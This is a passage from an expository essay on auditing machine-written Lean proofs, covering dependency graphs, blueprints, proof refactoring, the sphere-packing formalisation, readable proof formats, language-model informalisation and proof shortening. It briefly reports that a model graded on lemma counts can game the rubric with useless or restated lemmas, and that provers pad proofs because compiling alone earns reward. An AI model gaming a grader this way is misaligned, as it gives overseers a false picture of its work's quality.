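| `slot_bound` (theorem) | `minSlots` is at most `maxClashes` + 1 | `Exams`, `maxClashes`, `minSlots` | `greedy`, `greedy_valid`, `greedy_bound`, `minSlots_le` |

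To find what affects the meaning of `slot_bound`, we start there and follow every arrow except those that come from a theorem's proof. Its statement leads to `Exams`, `maxClashes` and `minSlots`. From `maxClashes` we reach `clashes`, and from `minSlots` we reach `IsValid` and `exists_valid`. The statement of `exists_valid` leads only to nodes we have already reached, so the search stops with seven of the twelve nodes.

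It may seem odd that one of the seven is a lemma. The reason is in how the development defines `minSlots`:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def minSlots (E : Exams) : ℕ := Nat.find (exists_valid E)
```

The property that `Nat.find` uses here appears only in the statement of `exists_valid`, so a reader needs that statement, but not its proof.

If we follow the arrows from proofs as well, we also reach `greedy`, `greedy_valid`, `greedy_bound` and `minSlots_le`, which makes eleven. No arrow leads to `minSlots_pos`, so a reader can ignore it. How much she has to read depends on her purpose:

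| Purpose | Definitions | Theorem statements | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what `slot_bound` means | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Follow the outline of the argument | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Check every step by reading | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Mistakes in the two groups of nodes have different effects. If `greedy` wrongly put every exam in the same slot, `greedy_valid` would be false and the kernel would reject any proof of it. But if `maxClashes` wrongly returned the total number of exams, the kernel could still accept every proof, and the theorem would be trivial because each exam could have its own slot.

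### Finding what to read

The rule for skipping arrows comes from Lean Compass, a search built into the dependency-graph viewer described in *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026). The search treats mathlib and Lean's standard library as trusted, covers only a project's own declarations, and always keeps axioms. The result is roughly the audit surface, which an auditor would otherwise have to trace by hand. In the viewer, she can record her confidence in each remaining declaration.

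Yanahama and Sannai tried the search on six projects. For eight theorems about prime numbers, it cut between 213 and 315 declarations down to one or two. When only one remains, the statement uses only library terms, so there are no local definitions to check. For Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, five of 1,963 declarations remained. The reduction was much smaller in projects with many definitions of their own. In a formalisation of a cryptographic signature scheme, it averaged 27%, and for one theorem eight of the nine declarations remained.

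The high percentages slightly overstate the tool's benefit, because they compare it with reading every lemma, which nobody needs to do to understand a statement. The number of declarations left to read is a more useful measure. For Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory, 94 remained, and reading them could take a specialist days if the definitions are difficult. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure reading time.

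### Blueprints

Many Lean teams draw a dependency graph of the proof before most of the code exists. They write a blueprint that breaks the proof into small definitions and lemmas, and Patrick Massot's tool leanblueprint turns it into a web page that includes the graph. Authors mark by hand which items each statement or proof uses, and which items already have a formal version. Dashed arrows show what a statement uses and solid arrows show what a proof uses, so readers can distinguish the items needed to understand a result from those needed to prove it.

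Teams use the graph to divide the work. A contributor can pick one unproved lemma and prove it from the statements it depends on, without understanding the rest. The 2023 formalisation of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa proof by Tao and others was organised this way, using a blueprint with 218 nodes and 403 arrows.

The same page can serve an auditor as a map of the finished proof, but she should check that it is accurate. Hand-marked arrows go out of date as the code changes. A blueprint can also drift from the paper it describes when someone rewrites the argument to make it easier to formalise, as Venturim and colleagues point out. The blueprint for Maryna Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing in eight dimensions deliberately replaces her proof of two inequalities with a later one by Seewoo Lee, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing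 in Dimension 8*. A complete formal proof that follows this blueprint would not check Viazovska's own argument for the inequalities.

*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) addresses the outdated arrows. Users attach the prose for each item to its Lean declaration, and the tool uses the code to work out the arrows and whether each proof still contains a `sorry`. People still have to write the prose and confirm that it matches the declaration.

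When Zhu and colleagues converted five large projects, they found several errors in the hand-made blueprints. The one for Carleson's theorem included a result that the proof did not use, because the code used a related theorem instead. A blueprint about Brownian motion lacked an arrow, so a lemma that was used appeared unused. Exposing these errors with the tool required no mathematical understanding, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether readers understand a proof better with the corrected graph.

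An unexpected gap in the graph can also reveal a wrong statement. In a project on prime numbers, Tao noticed that the AI-generated proof of a lemma for Erdős problem 392 used none of the lemmas around it. The statement was valid Lean but did not have the intended meaning. If a supposedly hard theorem uses none of the lemmas meant to prove it, its statement may be too weak or its hypotheses contradictory, though there may also be an innocent explanation, such as a shorter proof.

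### Graphs of written proofs

A paper without a formal version has a dependency graph too, but it has to be inferred from the prose. The tool KnowTeX (Uskuplu, Moss and de Paiva, 2026) does this from the LaTeX source with eight fixed rules. If the proof of a theorem refers to Lemma 3, it adds an arrow between them. If a definition introduces the word "kernel", later statements that contain the word get an arrow to that definition. If a corollary has no references, KnowTeX links it to the theorem before it, which is only a guess. The user then reviews the arrows in a table, deleting wrong ones and adding missing ones. The table highlights cycles, which may mean that the paper's argument is circular.

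Uskuplu and colleagues tested the rules on the Freiman–Ruzsa blueprint after removing its hand-marked arrows. The tool recovered about 76% of them, and about 90% of the arrows it drew were correct. Its errors on a set of 611 undergraduate definitions included confusing "functional" with "function" 77 times.

For an audit, missing arrows matter more than extra ones. An extra arrow wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, but a quarter of the arrows are missing, so she could skip a lemma that the theorem needs. The inferred graph is therefore a good first draft for someone who will read the paper anyway, but it is too incomplete to be a good guide to what she can skip.

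A graph of the paper's proof may be more useful next to the graph of the Lean code. If the paper derives its main theorem from a lemma, but the formal theorem doesn't depend on the formal version of that lemma, the two arguments probably differ at that point. Comparing the graphs would not catch every mismatch. In OpenAI's pressure-flux bound, for example, the paper and the Lean code differ inside a proof. But the comparison takes little work and could help an auditor decide where to start.

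### Lemmas a reader can trust without their proofs

The usefulness of a map depends on how its lemmas are stated. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, a reader can rely on its statement and skip its proof, but this saves time only if she can understand the statement by itself, as she can with `greedy_bound`. If a lemma has fifteen hypotheses copied from the middle of a longer argument, she has to go back to that argument to see what they are for.

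AI-written proofs often have too few lemmas of the useful kind, since a prover gets its reward when the proof compiles (measurements follow in the section on shortening proofs). Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, built a system that adds them afterwards, in four phases:

1. It picks out fragments of the proof that might be worth separating and turns each into a theorem of its own.
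2. It designs lemmas that are more general and more natural than those fragments.
3. It proves the new lemmas, using the old fragments as a guide.
4. It rewrites the original proof to use the lemmas and deletes the temporary theorems.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits the Lean code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro advises on which fragments to extract and how to state the lemmas.

One of their examples, a 1968 Putnam competition problem, asks for a proof that no sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers has the property that every compact set of rationals lies inside one of them. Suppose there were such a sequence. For each n, choose a rational qₙ that is within 1/(n + 1) of 0 but outside Kₙ. The numbers qₙ converge to 0, so together with 0 they form a compact set. This set must lie inside some Kₙ, but it contains qₙ, which is a contradiction.

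The original AI-written proof took 86 lines and buried this idea in a long argument about open covers. A simpler refactoring tool moved that argument into a lemma about exactly this set, with the same rate of convergence, and the file still had 84 lines. Proof-Refactor found two lemmas that make sense without the problem:

- Every non-empty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set.
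- If the nth term of a sequence is always within 1/(n + 1) of x, the sequence converges to x.

Mathlib already had the result that a convergent sequence and its limit form a compact set, and with these two lemmas the proof shrank to 52 lines. A mathematician can see at a glance that both lemmas are true, so she can concentrate on how the proof combines them.

Fu and colleagues compared the two tools on 96 AI-written proofs from PutnamBench, a collection of such competition problems. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5 on a rubric with five parts:

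| Part of the rubric | What earns a high score | Simpler tool | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The main proof is an outline, with the work spread over several lemmas | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Signature quality | Lemma statements are natural and general, without needless hypotheses | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Tactic quality | Automatic tactics close only routine steps | 3.97 | 4.19 |
| Reuse | Each lemma does real work and might be useful elsewhere | 3.84 | 4.24 |
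| Human readability | A person can follow the proof and repair it later | 3.67 | 4.18 |

The quality of the lemma statements, which matters most to an auditor, improved most. The evidence is only moderately strong. Human reviewers using the same rubric on 28 of the problems agreed with the model about which version was better 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a follow-up experiment, the full system lost 52% of comparisons and won 39%, even though its average improvement was positive, so large gains on a minority of proofs may account for much of the average. All the proofs were also single-file solutions to competition problems, far smaller than a research-level development.

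The rubric includes a warning about "fake modularity". A model that gets credit for the number of lemmas can produce many useless ones. Some restate another lemma under a new name, and others, like `minSlots_pos`, are never used in the proof. A model can also move the whole argument into one enormous lemma, which leaves a two-line main proof that looks clear. The dependency graph shows which lemmas are unused, and an enormous lemma may appear in it as a single node with nearly all the arrows. But the graph doesn't show whether a lemma's statement is good, so somebody has to read a sample of the lemmas.

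### The sphere-packing formalisation

Viazovska proved in 2016 that no packing of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than the one based on the E₈ lattice, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalise the proof in March 2024. Their team had a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean when Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., completed the formalisation in five days in February 2026. The code grew to 80,000 lines, and a clean-up cut it to 60,000. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, for a total of about 200,000 lines.

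The statement of the eight-dimensional theorem is short:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

People wrote the definitions behind it, and an expert could read them quickly. Someone who only wants to cite the theorem is well served.

Hariharan and colleagues report that, in the proof, Gauss introduced many small definitions with few or no basic lemmas about them, so other people can hardly use them. It also repeated similar arguments instead of extracting a common lemma. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2 had separate proofs. The team was still investigating how closely the code follows the intended argument. Auguste Poiroux, a coauthor of the paper, works at Math, Inc., so the criticism comes partly from inside the company.

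Even experts had trouble finding their way around the proof. After Hariharan invited comments on the Lean community's chat in *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Thomas Browning asked what had happened to an awkwardly shaped path of integration that the team had struggled with. The files where he expected to find it were gone, and whole folders seemed to have replaced them. Bhavik Mehta, one of the project's leaders, answered with a link to part of the argument, which Browning could have found without asking if he had had a good map.

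The mathematician David Bessis drew a harsher conclusion in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He contrasts mathlib, whose definitions and lemmas people designed for others to build on, with the sphere-packing code, which he thinks has no intelligible interface at all. He argues that people who prove theorems usually have to develop concepts along the way, which makes their proofs intelligible at least to themselves. An AI system can skip that work. Avigad adds in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand it better and to build libraries for later work, and a finished proof achieves neither by itself.

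Math, Inc. accepts part of this. The company wrote in its announcement that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story" and that organising and maintaining formal mathematics is the harder problem. It had already used Gauss to cut the code from a peak of 500,000 lines, and it promised to keep working with the project's maintainers. Some of the team also objected that Math, Inc. had finished their project without telling them. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company had not fully considered the consequences "in the excitement" and would be more careful.

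Bessis is right about most of the code, but "no intelligible interface" is too strong. Gauss also proved a general result about modular forms, the functions central to Viazovska's argument. The blueprint had proposed this result, though the main theorem did not strictly need it, and it is the sort of lemma other people can use. The company's answer is also incomplete, because removing 300,000 lines shortens the code but does not necessarily improve its lemmas. For the awkward path of integration, for example, Gauss proved only what the theorem needed for paths of that shape, and the team now wants to generalise the argument to a broader class.

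Readers of the eight-dimensional proof can start from the team's blueprint. For the 24-dimensional proof, Poiroux said that Gauss was given only the original paper, so an auditor has to work out the proof's structure from the code.

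## Reading individual steps

Once the dependency graph has narrowed an audit to a few lemmas, somebody has to read their proofs line by line. How long this takes depends on how much detail the proofs give. Ayala-Rincón and Silva, in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, write that readers spend their time filling gaps when a proof has too little justification and lose sight of the big picture when it has too much. A machine-written proof can have both faults, with a hard step left to one automatic call and fifty lines spent on an obvious fact.

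### One theorem in four forms

With automation, the theorem that n is even whenever n² is even has a one-line proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem even_of_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := by
  simpa [parity_simps] using h
```

The tactic `simpa` simplifies the hypothesis and the goal until they agree, here using mathlib's rules about even and odd numbers. One of those rules is that a power of m is even exactly when m is even and the exponent is not zero. Our theorem is a special case of this rule, so the script contains no argument of its own. A reader who doesn't run Lean can check little beyond the statement.

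A declarative proof states each intermediate claim before justifying it. This is the usual style in the proof assistant Mizar and in Isar, the structured proof language of the proof assistant Isabelle. It works in Lean too:

```lean
theorem even_of_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := by
  by_contra hn
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1 := Nat.not_even_iff_odd.mp hn
  have h₁ : n ^ 2 = 2 * (2 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k) + 1 := by rw [hk]; ring
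  have h₂ : Odd (n ^ 2) := ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k, h₁⟩
  exact Nat.not_even_iff_odd.mpr h₂ h
```

The first tactic introduces the assumption that n is not even. On each of the next three lines, the claim comes before `:=` and Lean's justification comes after it. Someone who knows very little Lean can read only the claims and check by hand that each follows from the earlier ones.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a similar style for proofs that no computer checks. In *How to Write a Proof* (Lamport, 1993), every step has a number, and its proof is either a short justification or a list of smaller numbered steps. His main example is the irrationality of √2, and it relies on our theorem as a lemma. In his style, a proof of the lemma might look like this:

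```text
Theorem. If n is a natural number and n² is even, then n is even.
Proof sketch: Odd numbers have odd squares, so n cannot be odd.
Assume: 1. n is a natural number and n² is even.
        2. n is not even.
Prove:  False.
```

1. Choose a natural number k such that n = 2k + 1.
   Proof: Assumption 2.
2. n² is odd.
   2.1. n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
        Proof: n² = (2k + 1)²         [Step 1]
                  = 4k² + 4k + 1      [Algebra]
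                  = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1   [Algebra]
   2.2. Q.E.D.
        Proof: Step 2.1 and the definition of odd.
3. Q.E.D.
   Proof: Step 2 contradicts assumption 1.
```

"Q.E.D." stands for the statement to be proved at the current level. A reader starts with steps 1 to 3 and goes down a level only where she has doubts. Every use of an assumption is explicit, so anyone who wants to weaken one can find all the places that depend on it with a text search.

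In ordinary prose, the proof is two sentences long. Suppose n is odd, so that n = 2k + 1 for some k. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd too.

| Form | What a reader can check without software | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Automated script | The statement | The argument, and the rules that the simplifier used |
| Declarative proof | Whether each claim follows from the earlier ones | The calculations inside tactics such as `ring`, and the reason for choosing these claims |
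| Numbered proof | Every step, down to the lowest level on the page | Whatever the author thought obvious at that level |
| Prose | The idea, and any step the reader can fill in herself | Omitted steps, and often the exact place where a hypothesis matters |

Suppose an author wrote 2k² + k instead of 2k² + 2k. In the declarative proof, `ring` would fail on that line. In the numbered proof and in fuller prose, only a careful reader would catch the mistake.

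Lamport's experience suggests that writing a numbered proof exposes errors that reading doesn't. He remembered a textbook proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem as faulty, but could find nothing wrong when he reread it. He found the error within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in numbered steps. He and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs in one of their papers and found serious mistakes in almost every one, though the theorems were correct. This is one author's testimony, and the benefit came from having to supply the missing details himself. An auditor who asks a model to restructure a suspicious proof may get plausible filler in the gaps, so she should rewrite the doubtful part herself.

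### Automatic steps that a reader can follow

A proof that uses automation can still be easy to read. In a 2025 talk, *Proofs and the tools they use*, Heather Macbeth compared AI-written Lean proofs of competition problems with her own versions. Much of the AI-written code was irrelevant because the models did not account for how much their tactics could do. She recommended proofs with few steps, each a call to a standard algorithm "with a precise scope", and described this style as hard to write but easy to read.

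One of her examples is a 1987 problem about integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. Her proof observes that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and lets Lean work through the cases. A reader can confirm the bound by solving for y²:

$$
y^2=\frac{30x^2+517}{3x^2+1}\le 517 .
$$

She knows exactly what the computer did with the remaining 45 values of y and has no need to see it.

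In our declarative proof, `ring` is this kind of step, since it only proves algebraic identities and the reader can multiply out the brackets herself. The `simpa` call in the one-line script is less transparent because it could use any of a large set of rules. Writing `simpa?` instead makes Lean list the rules it used. Macbeth did not test her versions on readers, and the AI systems she criticised are more than a year old. Still, an auditor can use her distinction to decide which automatic calls need expanding.

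### Displaying the proof state

The information missing from a tactic script is mostly the proof state, meaning the facts available at each point and the goal that remains. Lean's Infoview panel displays it next to the code. After the `obtain` line of our declarative proof, it shows:

```text
n : ℕ
h : Even (n ^ 2)
hn : ¬Even n
k : ℕ
hk : n = 2 * k + 1
⊢ False
```

In a proof state, the goal comes after the symbol ⊢. Alectryon records these states and puts them in a web page, so readers don't need a proof assistant to see them. Paperproof draws them as a diagram in which hypotheses lead down towards the goal. Developers can also use Lean's widgets to make displays, such as diagrams, for a particular subject.

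These displays are less useful where a proof relies on automation, because they can show what an automatic call achieved but not how. In the one-line version of our theorem, for example, the display shows the hypothesis and goal before `simpa`, and no goals after it.

### Expanding a proof on demand

Lamport thought the ideal way to read a numbered proof would be a hypertext system that hides the lower levels until the reader asks for them. Patrick Massot and Kyle Miller have built a prototype of a similar system, which turns Lean files into web pages of mathematical prose where a reader can expand a step to see its proof or display the current goal. Miller (2025), in *From Lean to Natural Language and Back*, gives the example of a passage from Rudin's analysis textbook, where a student may wonder why Rudin chooses a certain x or what remains to be proved. Anyone writing an interactive version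 by hand would have to answer every such question in advance, which is at least as much work as writing a formal proof. The program can generate the answers from a formal proof.

Fixed rules produce all the prose. Each tactic has a "describer" that turns its effect into a sentence, and for tactics such as `exact` the program first breaks the proof term into simpler steps. Massot and Miller aim for output that is "not wrong", meaning that a sentence may be clumsy, ambiguous or incomplete but should not be false. If a rule has a bug, the developers can find and fix it for all later documents, whereas more training only makes a language model's mistakes less likely.

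The disadvantage is that people have to write rules for each area of mathematics, and in 2025 the rules mainly covered topology. Many of the local definitions in OpenAI's August release would need their own wording before a program like this could describe them naturally.

### Translation by a language model

Language models can informalise proofs on almost any subject, but they can misstate a formal step in fluent prose. Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, constrain the model in three ways. They give GPT-4.1-mini one tactic at a time, with the proof state before and after it. They also supply prose descriptions of the mathlib results that the tactic cites, and they require the model to fill in a sentence template for that kind of tactic. The template for a rewriting step, for example, has gaps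 for the theorems used, the old goal and the new one. The model then combines these sentences into a proof, starting with the innermost subproofs and working outwards.

One author graded 1,242 translated steps from 38 formal proofs based on a calculus textbook. About 89% were correct, and 5% contained misinformation. The rest left something out, included something unnecessary or contained untranslated Lean. The 5% amounts to 64 steps, or between one and two per proof, although the later summary may remove some of these errors. When the model worked without templates, only 54% of steps were correct, but the share with misinformation fell to 2.5%. Hattori and colleagues explain that these sentences referred to fewer specific variables, hypotheses and theorems, so there was less to get wrong. A vague translation without visible mistakes is therefore not good evidence that the model understood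 the step.

They also tested the summaries on 17 proofs by checking whether each mentioned the main points of the textbook's argument. Summaries built outwards from the subproofs scored 86%, and those made from all the steps at once scored 83%. More importantly, four of the 17 all-at-once summaries contained invented reasoning or serious inconsistencies, while the others had no significant deviations.

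Even so, some of the published examples contain errors. One Lean theorem states that, in a real normed vector space, the interior of a closed ball of radius r ≠ 0 is the open ball of the same radius. The translation omits the condition r ≠ 0 and replaces the vector space with "a metric space", which makes the theorem false. In the integers with the usual distance, the closed ball of radius 1 around 0 is {−1, 0, 1}. Every set of integers is open, so this ball is its own interior, but the open ball contains only 0.

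The translated proof of Heron's formula, which gives the area of a triangle from its sides, contains two less harmful errors. It mixes up the sides opposite two of the corners, which doesn't matter because the formula treats those sides alike. It also claims that 2ab is nonnegative because it "appears multiplied by sin γ", when the true reason is that a and b are lengths. The Lean code proves this with `positivity`, a tactic that gives no explanation in the script, so the model seems to have invented one.

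An auditor who uses such a translation should first compare its hypotheses with those of the formal statement, since a missing hypothesis can change the theorem. She should then check the places where the code calls an automatic tactic.

### Programs that prove in a human manner

A program can avoid the problem of translation by searching for a proof in steps that people would take and recording those steps in prose. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) describes a program that does this for elementary theorems, mostly about metric spaces. Its moves include expanding a definition, drawing a conclusion from the known facts and working backwards from the goal. It tries them in a fixed order of priority and discards facts it no longer needs.

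For example, to prove that the intersection of two open sets A and B is open, the program takes a point x in both. It finds a distance η such that every point within η of x lies in A, and a distance θ such that every point within θ of x lies in B. Working backwards, it then needs a positive δ no larger than either, and chooses the smaller. Each move adds a sentence from a template, and a final pass removes repetition. If the previous sentence states that x is in A, "since A is open and x ∈ A" becomes "therefore, since A is open".

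Ganesalingam and Gowers tested the program's proofs on readers of Gowers's blog. For each of five theorems, they posted the program's proof next to one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student, and asked for comments on clarity and style. None of the commenters suspected that a computer had written any of them. In a follow-up, readers knew that one proof in each set was the program's and voted on which it was. Each theorem received at least 300 votes, and roughly half the voters guessed correctly. All the program's proofs ended with "we are done", which gave voters a clue.

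The test showed that the program's style could pass for human, as almost any language model's can today. It did not measure whether readers understood the proofs. The readers' comments are more useful to an auditor. They wanted the proof to state the new goal after expanding a definition, and they disliked long explanations of how the program found a value such as the smaller of η and θ. They preferred the human versions for most of the theorems.

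HumanProof, the system Edward Ayers built for Lean 3 and described in *A Tool for Producing Verified, Explainable Proofs*, adds a formal check by producing a proof term for the kernel along with the prose. To prove an equation, it breaks the problem into smaller tasks and works through them to build a chain of equalities, like the one under step 2.1 of our numbered proof. The tactic `ring` instead reduces both sides to a standard form, which is efficient but doesn't give a person any steps to read.

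In both systems, the prose comes from the same steps as the proof, so it is much less likely to describe a different argument. But the systems handle only simple theorems. Ganesalingam and Gowers's program could not use contraposition or contradiction, so it could not have found this section's proof of our theorem.

### Linking prose to Lean

*Explorable Proofs* starts with a written proof and adds a formal one in the background. A coding agent writes a Lean proof with the claims in the same order as the prose, and a language model links the Lean claims to the sentences. The system compares successive proof states to find which earlier claims each step uses. It also runs the Lean proof on numbers the reader chooses. A language model writes the template for each worked example, but Lean supplies the values.

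Our theorem relies on the fact that an odd number has an odd square. A reader who chose n = 5 would see k = 2 and 25 = 2 · 12 + 1. If she chose n = 4, the system would flag the step n = 2k + 1, because no whole number k satisfies it. She would learn where the proof uses the assumption that n is odd.

The links are not fully reliable. For one of the proofs in its user study, the system recovered 19 of 22 dependencies. In another trial, on the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, the prose factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof substituted n = 2k + 1, so the sentences had no proper counterparts in the code. *Explorable Proofs* describes incorrect worked examples as the most serious risk, because readers may trust them more when they know a formal proof lies behind them.

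The study's 16 participants were computer science undergraduates. Each had 15 minutes to study a pair of related theorems with the tool and 15 minutes to study a different pair with the written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. Afterwards they described the proofs from memory and answered comprehension questions. An instructor who did not know which tool they had used compared the descriptions in pairs.

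| Measure | Explorable proofs | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's preference, first pair of theorems | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Instructor's preference, second pair | 90% | 10% |
| Average correctness of answers, from 0 to 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps put in the correct position in a scrambled proof | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. The other results favour the tool, including on a question that required more than memory. One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer two factors together and the inner two together, giving products that differ by 2. If the four numbers are r apart instead of 1, the products differ by 2r², and the constant added to get a square must be r⁴. A typical participant who had used the tool recognised that the constant must change with the spacing, but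 a typical chatbot user treated it as fixed.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Participants tried about 11 examples each with the tool but asked the chatbot fewer than three questions, so the speed of trying examples may have mattered more than the formal proof. The unfamiliar interface may also have made them pay more attention. No group had only the written proof, and nobody tested what participants remembered later.

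### Experiments in mathematics education

Earlier attempts to help students by changing the format of a proof were less successful. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested a format that Uri Leron had proposed in 1983. Leron's proofs start with a summary of the main ideas, and each lower level adds detail. A passage called an "elevator" may appear between levels to explain why the proof takes the direction it does. Many educators had recommended the format, and some had described its benefits as established, but Fuller and colleagues knew of no experiment that supported it.

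They interviewed six students who had read two proofs in this format, after a pilot with twelve others. Some liked the summaries, but many complained that the proofs "jumped around" and that they had to collect information from different places. In a larger experiment, students who read a structured proof were better at recognising a good summary of it than students who read an ordinary version. The structured-proof group did somewhat worse on questions about why particular claims held, how to transfer the ideas and how to apply them to an example, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

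The result seems plausible, since a summary at the top helps readers follow the outline, while moving the details further down separates claims from their reasons. But it may not apply to Lamport's format, which puts the proof of each step directly beneath it. Several mathematicians also thought one of the two proofs in the interviews had a needlessly complicated structure. An expandable document might keep the benefit of the summary without making readers jump back and forth, because the details open in place. In 2025, Miller still listed whether such documents improve learning as an open question.

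e-Proofs had even less effect. They were computer presentations in which students could see the logical links between lines and hear explanations of them. According to Fuller and colleagues, a 2010 experiment with a proof in real analysis found that students who used one did no better than students who read the plain text, either immediately or later. Compared with students who saw the same proof in a lecture, they did significantly worse both times. Yet students liked e-Proofs, as *Explorable Proofs* notes. This is a reason for caution about HumanProof, where the evidence is that mathematicians preferred its format to Lean.

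The order of a text can also matter. *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs* (Dee-Lucas and Larkin, 1990) reports three experiments with a total of 70 undergraduates. The students found a text harder to understand when it gave the proof of a principle before the principle itself, and they came away with a less complete picture of its content. Declarative and numbered proofs both state the claim first, but the reader of a tactic script often has to run the tactics to find out what they were meant to prove.

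### Choosing a form for each check

The declarative form is the best default for checking the steps of a formal proof. The reader sees each claim, the kernel has accepted its justification, and the proof state is available if she gets lost. It is also the easiest form to compare with a written proof, since she can put each claim next to the corresponding sentence. If the code is an automated script, she can ask a model to rewrite it with explicit claims and run the new version through the kernel. This is safer than asking for a prose translation, because Lean will reject a false claim. However, the rewritten proof may use a different argument, so it's not a reliable guide to the original.

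Where an argument has no formal version, a numbered proof gives an auditor the best chance of finding a gap, if she writes the doubtful part herself. Writing it takes a lot of time, and Lamport admitted that readers who only wanted the important ideas were less happy with the format. Prose serves those readers better, ideally with worked examples. A prose translation should not replace the formal statement when the auditor needs to determine what the theorem means.

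These recommendations rest more on what each form shows than on experiments. The studies that measured comprehension tested undergraduates on textbook material. The blinded reviews of Pistis used readers who knew Lean, but asked them about faithfulness to Euclid rather than testing their understanding. A specialist checking a research-level lemma may need fewer examples than a student and more help with unfamiliar definitions. Before checking a long proof, an auditor could test two forms on one lemma by planting an error in each and asking a colleague to find it.

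## Shortening a machine-written proof

Checking a proof line by line takes much longer when most of the lines are unnecessary. The AI system Seed-Prover proved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean, with 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) gives this example and attributes the length to training, which rewards such provers when Lean accepts their proofs and doesn't penalize redundant steps.

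One machine-written proof, for a 1990 Putnam problem, has to show that a sequence T satisfies T(n) = n! + 2ⁿ. It states this claim three times before starting the induction, with each restatement inside the proof of the previous one. Other proofs follow a step with a string of tactics, wrapped in `try` so that failed tactics don't stop the proof.

Language models can also write short proofs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, notes that more than a third of the proofs from the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than mathlib's own.

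### Deleting steps and searching for new ones

The simplest way to shorten a proof is to delete steps that do nothing. Lean has a linter (a program that flags questionable code) to detect tactics that leave the proof state unchanged. When Gu and colleagues removed such tactics from two sets of machine-written proofs, the proofs became only 9% and 7% shorter on average. An auditor loses nothing when these tactics are removed, because the argument stays the same. But most of the excess is in steps that change the proof state unnecessarily, and removing those requires a different proof.

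A computer can search for a shorter proof. Tao's Equational Theories Project studied which algebraic laws imply which others, for a single operation ⋄ with no other assumed properties. For one implication, the automatic prover Vampire found a 62-step proof that nobody could understand, and Tao challenged people to find another. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) used a tool called Krympa to shorten the Vampire proof to 20 steps.

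Krympa treats every intermediate result in the long proof as a possible lemma. It uses Vampire and a second prover, Twee, to try to prove each one from the axiom alone, then with the earlier lemmas, and then in a more general form. It assembles the shortest of the resulting proofs into a proof with up to three segments, trying different lemmas as the points where the segments meet.

Its largest reduction was from 151 steps to 10. The problem is to show that the law

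$$
x = y\diamond\big((z\diamond x)\diamond(y\diamond x)\big)
$$

for all x, y and z implies x⋄x = (y⋄(z⋄x))⋄x. The short proof depends on two lemmas:

$$
(x\diamond y)\diamond(z\diamond y)=z\diamond(y\diamond y),
\qquad
y=x\diamond\big(x\diamond(y\diamond y)\big).
$$

To prove the lemma on the left, we write P for its left-hand side. The law, with its variables renamed, gives z⋄P = y. Applying the law to P gives P = z⋄((z⋄P)⋄(z⋄P)), which is z⋄(y⋄y). For the other lemma, the law gives y = x⋄((x⋄y)⋄(x⋄y)), and the first lemma shows that the bracket equals x⋄(y⋄y). A chain of seven equalities, using only these lemmas, completes the proof.

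A person can check all this with a pencil, which is hardly possible with 151 steps. The shorter proof still doesn't show why anyone would consider P, a weakness it shares with Zagier's proof about sums of two squares. Kondylidou and colleagues claim only that the shorter proofs are "arguably easier to understand".

They also ran Krympa on 1,431 problems from the project. For the 117 whose original proofs had at least 15 steps, the average length fell from 26.3 steps to 11.4. However, the number of steps doesn't measure the size of the expressions, and some lines of the 20-step proof contain more than a dozen operations. Bruno Le Floch, who found a proof of about the same length with pen, paper and another prover, suggested counting the size of terms as well.

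### ProofOptimizer

Krympa handles only equations. Gu and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to shorten Lean proofs of any kind, and they use Lean to reject its mistakes. They measure length in Lean tokens, which are roughly the names, numbers and symbols in the code. Comments, line breaks and the length of names do not affect the count.

The model makes k attempts at each proof. An attempt scores its own length if Lean accepts it and it is shorter than the original, and otherwise it scores the original length. The lowest score is called min@k. For an original proof of length |p|, the relative reduction is

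$$
\text{red@}k = 1-\frac{\text{min@}k}{|p|}.
$$

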